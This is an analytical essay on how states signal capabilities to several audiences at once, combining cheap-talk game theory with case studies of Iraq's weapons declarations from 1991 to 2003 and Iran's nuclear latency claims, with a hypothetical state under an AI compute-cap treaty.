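Smaller differences leave room for vague but truthful claims. Suppose one listener is an ally that wants exactly what A wants, and the inspectors' bias is +1/4. The most A can credibly say in public is whether its capability lies in the top quarter of the scale. A does slightly better by combining public and private talk. It announces whether its capability is above or below about 0.73 and, if it is above, privately tells the ally the exact figure. A's expected loss is then 0.129, compared with 0.135 for public talk alone and 0.146 for private talk alone. A government would be following roughly this plan if it announced that a model had passed a danger threshold and then gave its allies the details.

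The same mathematics applies to a single listener who is equally likely to have either of two biases, when the speaker does not know which. This reasonably describes B if B does its own inspecting, because A may not know whether B's generals or its treaty officials will decide how to respond.

### Why a tempting lie may deceive nobody

The listeners in these models know what the speaker wants, so A does not fool the inspectors into believing it is compliant when w1 is −8, or the generals into believing it is over the cap when v2 is −6. If w1 is −8, A says that it is within the cap whether or not it is. Inspectors who understand this learn nothing from the claim, so if they put the chance of a breach at 30% before A spoke, they still do afterwards.

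The audiences usually learn nothing from the statement, rather than coming to believe something false. But Goltsman and Pavlov note that some information can still get through if a speaker in one of the situations tells the truth part of the time.

Rational inspectors can still be wrong about a particular country. If they clear A when they see a 30% chance of a violation, they will be wrong in three cases out of ten, but they know this, and A's statement has made their judgement no worse. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, draw a similar distinction between deception and bluffing in poker. A bluff exploits an opponent's uncertainty without giving the opponent an incorrect belief, whereas deception requires a false belief, which ordinary models of cheap talk do not allow.

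So the four payoffs show which lie would be tempting, but they do not show that official claims will err in that direction. That would happen only if lying has some downside for the speaker or some listeners believe what they hear.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) models a speaker who wants to seem stronger than it is and bears a cost that rises ever faster with the size of the lie. The cost might come from audits and penalties, the work of falsifying records, or a dislike of lying. Almost every speaker in the model still exaggerates. Listeners expect this and correct for it, so they underestimate an honest speaker. If everyone exaggerates by a fifth, listeners will take an honest claim of 100 to mean about 83.

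Speakers near the top of the scale have little room to exaggerate, so the strongest cluster at the highest claims and listeners cannot fully tell them apart. Claims come close to the truth when lying has very serious consequences for the speaker. If it has almost none, claims are extremely inflated and listeners learn much less from them.

Kartik stresses that the listeners are not systematically deceived. A historian who compared a government's claims with its secret records might find large and consistent exaggeration, even though foreign intelligence officers had allowed for it at the time. Evidence that official claims were too high is therefore weak evidence that they fooled anyone. The same reasoning should apply in reverse to a speaker that wants to seem weaker, but Kartik's speaker has only one audience. With two, whether the speaker overstates or understates its strength presumably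 depends on which audience matters more and which lie is easier to tell.

A claim can also have consequences that don't depend on whether anyone believes it. During the inflation of the 1970s, many American companies kept an accounting method that made their profits look higher, although switching would probably have cut their taxes. Farrell and Gibbons suggest that they wanted to impress investors, who saw the same profit figures as the tax authority. They point out that reporting these profits was not cheap talk, because the tax bill depended directly on the reported figure. Treaty declarations may work the same way. If each declared data centre automatically brought another inspection, a country that declared one would face that extra inspection even if the inspectors already knew about the site.

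Credulous listeners are the other source of predictable error. Kartik and colleagues imagine a speaker that cares about the average response of a crowd, some of whom take every claim literally while the rest work out the truth. At least on a scale with no upper limit, the speaker exaggerates more when fewer listeners are credulous. Suppose a fifth of the crowd is credulous and the speaker wants the average belief to be 10 points above the truth. Since only the credulous fifth can be misled, the speaker has to mislead them by 50 points. If only a tenth were credulous, it would have to mislead them by 100.

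This fits a stock market, where the price reflects many people's opinions, better than it fits a decision to go to war. B has few generals, and they have intelligence officers to help them discount what A says. Still, Kartik and colleagues find that a speaker will also exaggerate to a single listener if it thinks that listener might be credulous.

### Refusing inspections

A government can also leave others unsure whether it has weapons by refusing inspections. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, model a small power that may secretly try to build advanced weapons and a big power that may attack it. They had Iraq in mind, among other countries. They find that even when the small power can admit inspectors who never make mistakes and cost almost nothing, both sides may be better off if it refuses, because doubt about whether it has weapons can partly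 replace the weapons themselves.

The small power does not know which of three kinds of leader it faces. Doves never attack, hawks attack whether or not the small power has the weapon, and opportunists attack only if they think it probably lacks the weapon.

Suppose 40% of possible leaders are doves, 50% are opportunists and 10% are hawks, and that the small power loses 100 in an attack if it is unarmed and 80 if it is armed. If inspections reveal everything, its expected loss when unarmed is 60, because opportunists and hawks both attack. Having the weapon reduces that loss by 52, to 8, because only hawks attack an armed state.

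Without inspections, the attacker cannot see whether the weapon exists, so building it does not make an attack less likely and only reduces the damage by 20 if one comes. If the weapon costs 10, the small power will certainly build it under inspections, but without them it will do so only if it thinks the chance of an attack is at least 50%. It therefore builds the weapon some of the time, and the possibility that it has deters some of the opportunists.

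In simpler models, a small power that has the weapon proves it, so everyone infers that a state without proof is unarmed. Baliga and Sjöström avoid this result by allowing a small chance that the small power is "crazy" and might share its weapons with terrorists. Revealing a weapon may then make a state look crazy and invite an attack, so an armed state also has a reason to keep quiet.

The argument holds only for weapons of moderate cost. If the weapon is very expensive, the small power will not build it even under inspections, so the big power loses nothing by insisting on them. If it is very cheap, the small power will probably build it anyway, and at least some opportunists would rather know whether it has. At moderate costs, ambiguity can make every kind of big power better off by making the small power less likely to build the weapon.

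However, ambiguity leads some opportunists to attack a state that turns out to be armed, when inspections would have deterred them. These mistakes can leave the small power worse off under ambiguity even when the big power is better off.

Baliga and Sjöström also let the big power send a message before the small power decides whether to arm. Opportunists may demand inspections, because the results would affect what they do. Doves and hawks have already decided what to do and mainly want the small power not to arm, so both send a conciliatory message. This works only if hawks are rare enough, relative to doves, for that message to reassure the small power. A demand for inspections then suggests that the big power could be deterred, while a conciliatory message might come from a hawk that has already decided to attack.

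*Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War* suggests that states may create such doubts deliberately. It describes two states that start with no secrets from each other. When they invest in their armed forces, each has an incentive to keep the other unsure how much it has invested, even though this creates a risk of war.

Benson and Wen (2012), in *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity*, doubted that the benefits of ambiguity were common. If they were, it would be hard to explain why about 190 countries had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, while only India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea remained outside. They compared ambiguity with inspections in a model that also lets the big power pay the small one to disarm. They found that ambiguity prevents both arming and attack, and is better for everyone, only under narrow conditions. The big power's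 worry about the weapon has to fall within a limited range. The small power has to gain enough from the weapon in a war to justify its cost, but gain even more from owning it.

They think India before its 1998 nuclear test may have met these conditions. It had rivals in China and Pakistan and wanted the status of a nuclear power, while the United States was less worried about an Indian bomb than about a North Korean one. In most other cases, inspections were more likely to bring peace and prevent the spread of weapons. The big power was also more willing to pay for disarmament when there were inspections, since it was less likely to waste its money.

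Inspections sometimes made an attack more likely in their model. A big power that sees a country arm may conclude that the country badly wants the weapon, and attack when it would otherwise have waited. The disagreement with Baliga and Sjöström is mostly about how often the conditions for useful ambiguity arise, which neither model can show without evidence about real governments.

### Two adversaries

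*Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* (Hummel, 2015) studies a small power with two adversaries. One is inclined to attack if the country is weak, and the other is inclined to attack preemptively if the country is developing a strong military. Hummel finds that whether the country can remain ambiguous about its military capacity depends on how hawkish its adversaries are and how accurate their intelligence is.

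Suppose a country's neighbour will attack if it thinks the chance that the country is strong is below 20%, and a distant great power will attack if it thinks the chance is above 60%. The neighbour attacks if the country proves that it is weak, and the great power attacks if it proves that it is strong. If both put the chance at 40%, neither attacks, so the country is safer than it would be if both were certain of the truth or of a lie.

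More hawkish adversaries would narrow the safe range. If the neighbour attacked below 45% and the great power above 35%, no shared estimate would deter them both. Good intelligence is also dangerous, because it moves both estimates towards the truth, which is either 0% or 100%. Poor intelligence can be dangerous too, because the adversaries might make different mistakes, with the neighbour's estimate at 10% and the great power's at 70%.

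The adversaries in this example act on what they believe about the country's strength, so an exaggeration that deters the neighbour may provoke the great power. A successful bluff is therefore less useful to this country than to one that faces only enemies who attack weak countries.

### Claims backed by proof

Koessler (2008), in *Lobbying with two audiences*, found that mutual discipline disappears if the speaker can certify its claims instead of relying on cheap talk.

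A's original payoffs show why. If A is over the cap, it gains 5 by privately proving this to B's generals, so if it shows them no proof, they conclude that it is within the cap. Likewise, a compliant A gains 4 by proving its compliance to the inspectors, so if it shows them no proof, they conclude that it is over the cap. Each audience now learns the truth from private talk, which was worthless before, so A no longer needs a public audience to keep it honest. This assumes the audiences know that A could have produced the proof, which they could not take for granted with a claim about AI.

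Proof also makes possible the case that Farrell and Gibbons ruled out, which Koessler calls mutual subversion. The speaker reveals everything to each listener in private but not to both in public. Suppose A faces both the heavy penalty for a breach (w1 = −8) and the danger of invasion (v2 = −6). In private, each audience learns the truth as before, and A gets 5 − 8 = −3 if it is over the cap and −6 + 4 = −2 if it is within it. In public, one piece of proof would inform both audiences and give A the same poor results. If the generals are cautious and the inspectors lenient, A can prove nothing and get 5 if it is over the cap or 4 if it is within it.

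Koessler shows that in such cases the speaker is always better off in public. A might therefore insist on open meetings and offer no evidence there, even if it had complied with the treaty and could prove it.

The private half of this result depends on the two audiences not sharing information. If A privately proved to B's generals that it had broken the treaty, they could give the proof to the inspectors and damage A without attacking it. If A foresaw this, it would keep the proof from the generals too.

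## Deliberate ambiguity: Iraq, 1991 to 2003

American-led forces invaded Iraq in March 2003 expecting to find chemical and biological weapons and an effort to build nuclear ones. They found some chemical shells from the 1980s and no active programmes. Iraq had said for years that it had nothing left, and hardly any government had believed it.

One popular explanation is that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, wanted the UN to believe these denials and Iran to doubt them. If so, he faced the same problem as State A and tried to solve it by being deliberately ambiguous.

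Whether the ambiguity was deliberate depends on what Saddam intended. Ambiguity can arise by accident, when a government tells the truth and nobody believes it. It is a policy only if the government wants others to stay unsure and passes up chances to settle the matter. A government that conceals or bluffs instead wants others to feel sure of something false.

Israel has followed a policy of nuclear ambiguity since the 1960s. Its governments neither confirm nor deny that it has nuclear weapons, and say only that it will not be the first country to introduce them to the Middle East. Nearly all foreign experts think it has them, but the policy spares Israel's neighbours and its American ally from having to respond to an open announcement. Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it does not have to declare any weapons to inspectors and breaks no agreement by staying silent.

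Iraq did not have that option. From April 1991 it had to declare its weapons, and its denials were false at first and later true. For Saddam, a policy of ambiguity would have meant issuing denials that he hoped Iran would disbelieve. Good evidence of such a policy would be an order, a hint or a private remark showing that he wanted Iran to doubt them.

### Disarmament without proof

Saddam was open about his chemical weapons before the Gulf War. In April 1990 he threatened to make fire "eat up half of Israel" if it attacked Iraq. Just before the ground war in February 1991, he announced that one of his missiles could carry nuclear, chemical and biological warheads, though Iraq was still a few years from having a nuclear warhead. Both statements appear in *Regime Strategic Intent*, a chapter of the Iraq Survey Group's 2004 report. The group, led by Charles Duelfer, searched for the weapons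 after the 2003 invasion, and its report is usually called the Duelfer Report.

After the coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council set the terms of the ceasefire in Resolution 687. Iraq had to give up all nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, along with missiles that could fly further than 150 kilometres, and let inspectors check. If Iraq complied, the Council could lift the economic sanctions. These hurt badly because Iraq had imported about 70% of its food, medicine and agricultural chemicals before the war. But the resolution did not oblige the Council to lift them, and several of its members had just fought Iraq.

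According to Braut-Hegghammer (2023), a political scientist who has studied captured Iraqi records and the personal archives of scientists and inspectors, Iraqi weapons scientists recommended full disclosure. They doubted that Iraq could hide programmes with thousands of employees from inspectors who could go anywhere. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, overruled them and decided to declare only what foreigners already knew. Iraqi intelligence officers complained that they could not keep up the cover stories for long.

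In the summer of 1991, inspectors photographed a convoy carrying away equipment that had no use outside a nuclear weapons programme. Hans Blix, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, offered Iraqi officials a way to save face by suggesting that they might have misread the resolution. The officials insisted that no programme existed, but admitted to one within days.

In 1991, Iraq still had thousands of chemical weapons, and some biological ones, that inspectors had not found. It secretly destroyed them that year instead of handing them over, and got rid of most of the records that could have shown the destruction. Several officials later independently explained that they had feared an attack if Iraq admitted to weapons that nobody knew about. Inspectors wanted to account for every rocket and warhead, but never fully could.

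Sometimes Iraq had proof but could not use it without revealing another secret. Records of how it had used and destroyed its Scud missile propellant would have supported its claim to have disarmed. They would also have shown that Iraq had made its own oxidizer before 1991, so it hid them. The example comes from "Sanctions with Inspectors," the chapter on Iraq in Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* (2025).

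By August 1991 Saddam felt cheated, complaining in a recorded meeting that he had given the Americans everything and got "not even a piece of bread" in return. In 1992 the inspectors privately told Washington and London that Iraq's banned weapons no longer threatened the region and that the remaining work was essentially accounting. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq resisted long-term monitoring until November 1993 because it expected sanctions to last as long as the inspectors stayed.

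### The confessions of 1995 and the end of inspections

By early 1995 the inspectors had strong evidence of a biological weapons programme. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, wanted to admit to it so that France and Russia, which favoured easing sanctions, could defend Iraq in the Security Council. Kamel objected that Iraq had hidden the biological weapons inside its chemical declarations, so admitting to the programme would reopen every file. As a compromise, Iraq admitted in July to making large quantities of biological agents but denied ever putting them into weapons, a claim Braut-Hegghammer calls ridiculous.

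On 7 August Kamel fled to Jordan and began talking to UN inspectors and American intelligence officers. Iraqi officials hurriedly listed what he knew. They packed hidden documents, microfiches and videotapes into boxes, locked them in a henhouse on his chicken farm and hinted that the inspectors should look there. Iraq then admitted that it had filled missile warheads with biological agents and had started a crash programme to build a nuclear weapon in 1990.

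The CIA concluded years later that Iraq's handover of documents at the chicken farm was a real attempt to come clean while blaming Kamel. At the time, the new admissions made Iraq look even better at lying, because they included biological weapons the UN had not suspected.

The inspectors now wanted to know how Iraq had hidden so much for so long, and they asked to visit palaces and security offices. Meanwhile, American officials gave Saddam less reason to cooperate. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or without them. Iraq stopped cooperating in August 1998, and in October Congress made his overthrow official American policy. The inspectors left on 16 December, a day before American and British air strikes began.

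Iraq doesn't seem to have used the inspectors' absence to rearm. Braut-Hegghammer found that when scientists proposed new biological weapons work in the early 2000s, officials refused because the work would violate UN resolutions. In early 2002 the government considered answering American and British accusations by publishing its old declarations in newspapers. Officials objected that this would expose former suppliers, reveal details of Iraq's missiles and break non-proliferation rules, but none objected that it would expose an active programme.

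In November 2002 the Security Council found Iraq in breach and demanded a new declaration within weeks. Iraq submitted thousands of pages in December, but it left out some history it had previously declared because it feared Washington would treat anything suspicious as grounds for war. Critics then accused it of withholding information. The inspectors returned, and Iraqi officials had orders to let them in even without Iraqi escorts. Guards were also ordered never to mention nerve gas, which looked like an attempt to hide some even though they had none.

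According to press reports reproduced on immelman.us, Saddam told his top commanders three months before the invasion that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. This shocked the commanders, some of whom had been counting on those weapons.

### The case for deterrence by doubt

Saddam had reasons to want Iran to fear him. He believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iranian offensives in the 1980s and that his arsenal had kept the coalition from marching on Baghdad in 1991. In April 2001 Iran fired more than 60 missiles at a base belonging to an Iranian opposition group. The senior Iraqi officials whom Duelfer's team questioned all considered Iran their main enemy in the region.

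Duelfer's team concluded that Saddam publicly acted as though he had the weapons, and that his need to bluff, especially towards Iran, made it too dangerous to reveal clearly that he had none. The team wrote that Saddam believed the UN's inconclusive findings made Iran hesitate. Saddam compared inspections to a blow on a warrior's wrist, which can disable a strong arm.

Saddam gave a similar account after American troops captured him. The FBI questioned him in 20 formal interviews and at least five "casual conversations", and Battle (2009) published the records in *Saddam Hussein Talks to the FBI*. After the casual conversation on 11 June 2004, the interrogator George Piro wrote that Saddam believed Iraq "could not appear weak to its enemies, especially Iran" (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Saddam's Weapons Bluff Aimed at Iran*). According to the same notes, as quoted by The Spokesman-Review, the threat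 from Iran was "the major factor" in his refusal to let inspectors return.

Piro also asked about a June 2000 speech in which Saddam had said that Iraq could not be expected to give up its rifle and live with a sword while its neighbour had a rifle. Saddam replied that he had been addressing both the Security Council and Iran. He wanted the Council to make Iraq's disarmament part of a wider disarmament of the Middle East.

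An Iraqi general named the theory "deterrence by doubt" in interviews for a study commissioned by the American government. Other senior officials said that for months after the invasion they had thought Iraq might still have hidden weapons.

Much of this testimony comes from prisoners who faced prosecution. Duelfer's team warned that detainees tried to protect themselves and to blame people who could not contradict them. Saddam's cousin Ali Hasan al-Majid was the team's source for Saddam's wish to avoid looking weak and for his private remark that the "better part of war was deceiving". The team also named him as one of its least cooperative witnesses, who talked a great deal but never gave substantial information.

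Saddam's own statements have a different weakness, because investigators had a stake in what he said. Piro told Bergen (2023) that he had spent about seven months with Saddam, eventually five to seven hours a day, which may have encouraged candour. But emptywheel's *The Iraq Survey Group Leads Its Witness Saddam Hussein* (2009) points out that Duelfer had found no written plan to revive the weapons, so he badly needed Saddam to admit in person that he meant to do so. Even an admission that he intended to rearm after sanctions would not show that he was bluffing during them.

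The FBI notes don't clearly describe a bluff either. Saddam said that inspectors would have shown Iran where to do Iraq the most damage. A government could fear that even if everyone knew it had no chemical weapons, because inspectors also see air defences, bases and command posts. In another interview Saddam said Iraq had made a mistake by destroying weapons without UN supervision (Gulf News, *Saddam Hussain*). That unsupervised destruction was the main source of doubt about Iraq's weapons. If Saddam had wanted the doubt, he might have defended the decision, though he was speaking after he had lost power.

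The speech about the rifle is better evidence, since Saddam gave it in public before the war. Iran could have taken it as a hint. But it can also be read simply as a complaint that Iraq had to disarm alone, and Saddam explained it four years later, from prison.

Duelfer's team also found that no Iraqi leader described Iran as an imminent danger between 1991 and 2003. After 1998, Iraqi leaders judged that Iran's forces were in poor condition, and some thought other countries would stop an invasion, so Saddam relied mainly on diplomacy.

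### What the Iraqi records show

Saddam's government recorded many of its secret meetings, and American forces captured the tapes along with millions of pages of documents. *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood* (Helfont, 2023) reports that scholars have found no sign of deterrence by doubt in these records. The general who coined the phrase later withdrew the idea, saying that Western news reports had influenced him and that Saddam "never signaled the existence of WMD".

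Pauly also finds no new evidence that Saddam kept up doubt about his weapons to deter Iran, Israel or rebels at home. This does not prove that he didn't, since several former officials said he never spoke openly of bluffing. But he spoke freely about other secrets. On one tape from January 1991, he orders commanders to prepare germ and chemical warheads for use against Saudi and Israeli cities. In 1998, a week before Iraq broke with the inspectors, he assured his colleagues that it had no hidden weapons, "not even one screw".

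The records offer better explanations for the obstruction, including one from the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, whose findings Helfont summarises. In 1991 Saddam put the Special Security Organization, which also protected him from coups, in charge of hiding weapons. When inspectors later demanded to know how the weapons had been hidden, they were asking to examine the organization that kept him safe. American intelligence agencies had penetrated the inspection teams, and the United States had already attempted a coup. Saddam therefore had a strong reason to block the inspectors whether or not he had any weapons left.

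This explains the confrontations of the late 1990s better than the false declarations of 1991, when Iraq still had weapons to hide. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) covers the whole period and describes a government that could not escape its earlier lies. Confessing to more was unlikely to end sanctions, because each confession showed that the previous declaration had been false, but denying everything would not end them either. A confession could also incriminate the leaders, who had tested biological weapons on political prisoners and talked privately about the Nuremberg trials.

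Even small admissions were risky. *Harrer on Iraqi WMD* (2020), an extract from a history of the nuclear inspections, gives the example of a filament-winding machine that the inspectors seemed to have forgotten. If Iraq had mentioned it, the inspectors would have asked what else was missing. The nuclear scientist Jafar D. Jafar recalled that "one cover-up led to another".

After Kamel's defection Saddam ordered full cooperation, but his officials went on acting as if they had something to hide, according to the Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*. Braut-Hegghammer found that ministers spent hours pleading with their staff to believe the order was genuine. Some people hid centrifuge designs and other documents in their gardens, hoping to sell them or waiting for the government to fall. Saddam and his ministers repeatedly asked whether Iraq had any active programmes. Braut-Hegghammer thinks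 they asked because they were worried about scientists they could not control, rather than because they wanted such programmes.

Pauly accepts much of this but thinks it puts too much blame on Iraqi mismanagement. A threat works only if the target believes that giving in will end the punishment, and Washington never convinced Saddam of that. Pauly's best evidence is the timing of the confessions. Iraq tended to admit what it thought its opponents already knew and to hide the rest. When Kamel's defection suddenly exposed most of its secrets to them, Iraq admitted far more and handed over boxes of documents, which a leader who wanted to preserve doubt would have had less reason to do.

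But the pattern does not rule out a second motive, since Saddam could have feared punishment and also welcomed Iran's uncertainty. Pauly also concedes that his theory does not explain why Iraq readmitted inspectors in 2002, when it had less reason than ever to expect a reward. Deterrence by doubt does not easily explain their return either, because Saddam gave up much of his control over what outsiders could see by letting them in.

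Iraq tried to manage more than one audience, but its leaders mostly discussed those at the UN. The passages Pauly quotes from the 1995 debate over biological weapons concern what France, Russia and the United States would do, and none mentions Iran. A confession might help France and Russia defend Iraq, but it might also give the United States a new reason to punish it.

The Duelfer report is probably right that Iran was Saddam's main reason for wanting weapons of mass destruction again one day. The evidence that he deliberately kept Iran unsure whether he still had them is weak. His government sent mixed signals, but fear of punishment, secrecy about his bodyguards and disobedient officials can explain most of them. Baliga and Sjöström's model shows how refusing inspections could have deterred an attack, but it does not show that Saddam refused them for that reason.

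### Why others overestimated Iraq

Iraq's denials became more accurate over time, while its reputation for honesty got worse.

| Date | Iraq's claim | The truth |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1991 | It had no nuclear weapons programme | It had a large one, within a few years of a bomb |
| July 1995 | It had made biological agents but no biological weapons | It had made the weapons, then destroyed them in 1991 |
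| December 2002 | It had no forbidden weapons or active programmes | Largely true, apart from old shells and missiles that flew up to 30 km too far |

In October 1991 the CIA judged that Iraq was almost certainly obstructing inspectors more to preserve its options than to hide past misdeeds. This was reasonable at the time, because after the war Saddam had briefly ordered scientists to restart work on enriching uranium, and the inspectors had just caught his officials moving the equipment. But Braut-Hegghammer found that American officials never seriously revisited the judgement, even as Iraq cooperated more.

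The Foreign Service Journal (2010) describes how analysts came to assume that Iraq lied because it had weapons to hide. Some invented numbers show how much this assumption can affect an estimate. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 40% chance that Iraq still has forbidden weapons, and then catches it in a new lie. If an armed Iraq would have had a 60% chance of telling that lie and a disarmed one only a 5% chance, the analyst should be about 89% sure that Iraq is armed. But a disarmed Iraq might lie much more often to hide past crimes, foreign suppliers and its security services. If its chance of telling the lie were 40%, the analyst's estimate should rise only to 50%.

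The American government made this mistake in public in February 2003. Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN about intercepted messages in which senior Iraqis ordered a site cleaned before an inspection. According to Helfont, Iraqi records show the Iraqis feared inspectors would find residue from a programme that had ended long before.

The Carnegie Endowment (2004) found that before 2002 American intelligence was generally accurate about Iraq's nuclear and missile programmes but overestimated its chemical and biological weapons. Analysts seem to have missed how far the old stocks had decayed, and may have assumed that production would keep growing despite the inspections. The WMD Commission, a presidential inquiry, found no sign that the intelligence agencies had distorted the evidence, and concluded that they believed what they reported but were "simply wrong".

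The deterrence-by-doubt explanation partly excuses them, because it implies that Saddam set out to deceive them. The idea also predates the evidence usually cited for it. Braut-Hegghammer notes that UN inspectors suggested as early as 1992 that Iraq was afraid of looking disarmed to Iran. Some of the same people took part in the post-invasion investigation, which reached the same conclusion, so the two findings are not fully independent.

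Saddam also misjudged what the Americans knew. According to The Foreign Service Journal, he knew that Iraq had disarmed and felt that the Americans must know it too. If he believed this, he would have seen less need to prove that Iraq had disarmed and would have taken American accusations for a pretext.

More convincing denials might not have saved Saddam. President George W. Bush said in April 2002 that he had decided Saddam had to go, and in March 2003 he said privately that American troops would enter Iraq even if Saddam left. Pauly concludes that by then Iraq could have done nothing to prevent the invasion. Iraqi officials had reached the same view, and at a dinner in Baghdad in February 2003 the head of Iraq's monitoring agency told Blix, who now led the UN inspectors, that the war was "a done deal".

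## Claiming the ability and denying the weapon: Iran

After 1991, Iraq could not prove that it had almost nothing left of its weapons programmes. Iran, the neighbour Saddam feared, had considerable nuclear capability and often wanted people to know. For most of the past twenty years, its officials have claimed that Iran has mastered the technology a bomb would need, while insisting that it has no bomb and does not want one.

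The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars members such as Iran from making nuclear weapons but lets them enrich uranium for peaceful purposes under inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). An Iranian official who boasts about enrichment can therefore worry Israeli generals without admitting a breach to the inspectors. State A would find this harder because its treaty caps the computation that helps make its models strong.

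### What latency lets a state say

*What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (Brewer, 2026) treats latency, the ability to build a weapon quickly without having built it, as a spectrum. A country near the bottom might have a uranium mine and a research reactor, while one near the top has large enrichment plants, expertise in explosives and suitable missiles. Latency measures capability rather than intent, and many countries have some without any sign that they want a bomb.

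For Iran, the main ingredient is uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium contains about 7 such atoms in every 1,000, and centrifuges enrich it by removing the others. If the process wasted no uranium-235, reaching the roughly 4% used in power stations would mean removing about 825 of the 1,000 atoms. Reaching 60% would mean removing about 988, and reaching the 90% suited to weapons would mean removing only about four more. A country with a stock of 60% uranium has therefore done most of the enrichment work, even if it has never made weapons-grade material.

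Inspectors can count centrifuges and weigh uranium, so when their reports confirmed Iran's claims about its nuclear ability, its rivals no longer had to take its word for them. But nobody can inspect intentions, so Iran could still deny wanting a weapon whether or not the denial was true.

Litwak (2008), in *Living with Ambiguity*, cites the view of Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, that any country able to make fissile material in a civil programme is a "virtual" nuclear-weapons state. Negotiators could therefore reduce the ambiguity about Iran but never remove it, and Washington had to decide how much it could accept. Litwak thought American policy had made matters worse because the Bush administration never settled whether it wanted to change Iran's behaviour or its government, which gave Tehran a reason to keep its nuclear capability unclear as a deterrent.

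### Bargaining and hedging

A state can also offer restraint in exchange for concessions. Volpe (2017) argues in *Atomic Leverage* that it must convince the other side that it will build a bomb if it gets nothing and will stop if it gets what it wants. Greater latency makes the threat easier to believe but the promise harder. After studying South Korea, Japan and North Korea, Volpe places the "sweet spot", where both are believable, around the ability to produce fissile material.

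To illustrate the trade-off, suppose the bomb would do the other side 100 units of harm. A deal is then worth to that side 100 times the reduction in the chance of a bomb.

| Latency | Chance of a bomb without a deal | Chance of a bomb with a deal | Most the other side should pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 5% | 5 |
| Middling | 60% | 15% | 45 |
| High | 90% | 70% | 20 |

A country that advances past the middle row makes its threat to build a bomb somewhat more credible, but its promise to hold back loses much more credibility. Brewer thinks Iran was already past Volpe's sweet spot by 2023. It could easily threaten to build a bomb, but would have struggled to convince Israel and the United States that it would hold back if they gave it what it wanted.

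Narang (2017), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, distinguishes states that sprint openly for the bomb, hide the work, build it under a powerful ally's protection, or hedge. A hedger keeps the option of a bomb without deciding to build one. Narang's "hard hedgers" assemble many of the pieces of a working weapons programme and then stop short. PIR Center's *Seeking the bomb or a bomb option?* (2022) sets out the dates in Narang's 2022 book, in which Iran hid its programme from 1987 to 2003 and has been a hard hedger since. The book also credits the 2015 nuclear agreement with moving Iran from hiding to hedging, which does not quite fit those dates.

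A state that is hiding a weapons program has to deny the ability as well as the weapon, because others would ask what an enrichment plant is for. A state that is hedging can advertise the plant. If Narang is right that Iran switched from hiding to hedging in 2003, Iran should have understated its ability before then and described it accurately or overstated it afterwards.

### Iran's claims and the inspectors' counts

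In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran replied that it had not yet needed to declare the plant, because its arrangement with the IAEA required notice only six months before nuclear material arrived. Iranian officials also told inspectors that Iran had developed its centrifuges without testing them on nuclear material. Inspectors then found traces of enriched uranium, and in October 2003 Iran admitted the tests. The next month the IAEA reported that Iran had concealed its centrifuge work for 18 years.

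Those claims were far too low. Iran's denial that it had a weapons programme also understated what it had done, if American intelligence agencies were right to conclude with "high confidence" in November 2007 that it had halted one in 2003.

Bush administration officials credited their own hard line, above all the invasion of Iraq, with halting Iran's weapons work. In Litwak's reading, Iran stopped that work to remove any immediate excuse for an American strike, while speeding up enrichment at Natanz. Natanz was now a declared civilian site, so Iran could talk about it as a national achievement.

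On 9 April 2007 President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad announced at Natanz that Iran could produce nuclear fuel on an industrial scale, and Iran's chief negotiator indicated that 3,000 centrifuges were receiving uranium gas. Nine days later the IAEA put the number at 1,312 in a letter. Iran planned to install about 50,000 at the plant. The negotiator's figure was clearly too high in April, but by November inspectors counted nearly 3,000 centrifuges at work. The UN Security Council had ordered Iran to stop enriching, and a finished industrial plant would have made the order look futile.

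The American intelligence estimate of November 2007 helped Iran more than Iran's own denials had. Litwak writes that the estimate removed the immediate threat of American military action, and some IAEA officials privately thought it too generous to Iran. Unlike the Iranian government, American intelligence agencies had no obvious reason to make Iran look harmless.

Under the 2015 agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,100, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium. It also agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and to keep no more than 300 kg of the product. These limits were meant to ensure that Iran would need about a year to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Inspectors found Iran within the uranium limits until mid-2019, a year after the United States had withdrawn. Iran's declarations neither overstated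 nor understated the limited quantities, but it continued to deny past weapons work, which the IAEA's December 2015 review placed mainly before the end of 2003.

Even while Iran kept to the limits, its officials said publicly how quickly it could exceed them. In August 2017 Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of its atomic energy organisation, said Iran could be enriching to 20% again within five days. In January 2021 Iran resumed enriching to that level about five days after notifying the IAEA, as Salehi had said it could. His claim caused Iran no trouble with the inspectors because the agreement restricted what Iran held and did, and he was describing what it could do next.

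In April 2021, days after an explosion at Natanz that Iran blamed on Israel, Iranian officials announced that the country had enriched uranium to 60%. Iran declared 55.3% to the IAEA, so the public claim was slightly high, but samples from later that month showed levels of up to 63%.

Iran's statements about the purpose of this uranium are harder to score. It called the enrichment peaceful, and in March 2022 it began converting some of the stock into material for producing medical isotopes, making that portion useless for weapons. But NESA Center's *Snapback Standoff Strike Iran’s Converging Timelines* (2025) points out that Iran had made far more than civilian uses required. War on the Rocks interpreted the enrichment to 20% and 60% as pressure on Washington. If so, Iran's boast about enrichment was more informative than its stated reason for it.

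Ford (2025) notes that by early 2024 the IAEA had gone three years without the wider investigative powers Iran had accepted in 2015. It could still measure uranium at the declared plants, but could no longer track how many centrifuges Iran was making or look properly for undeclared sites.

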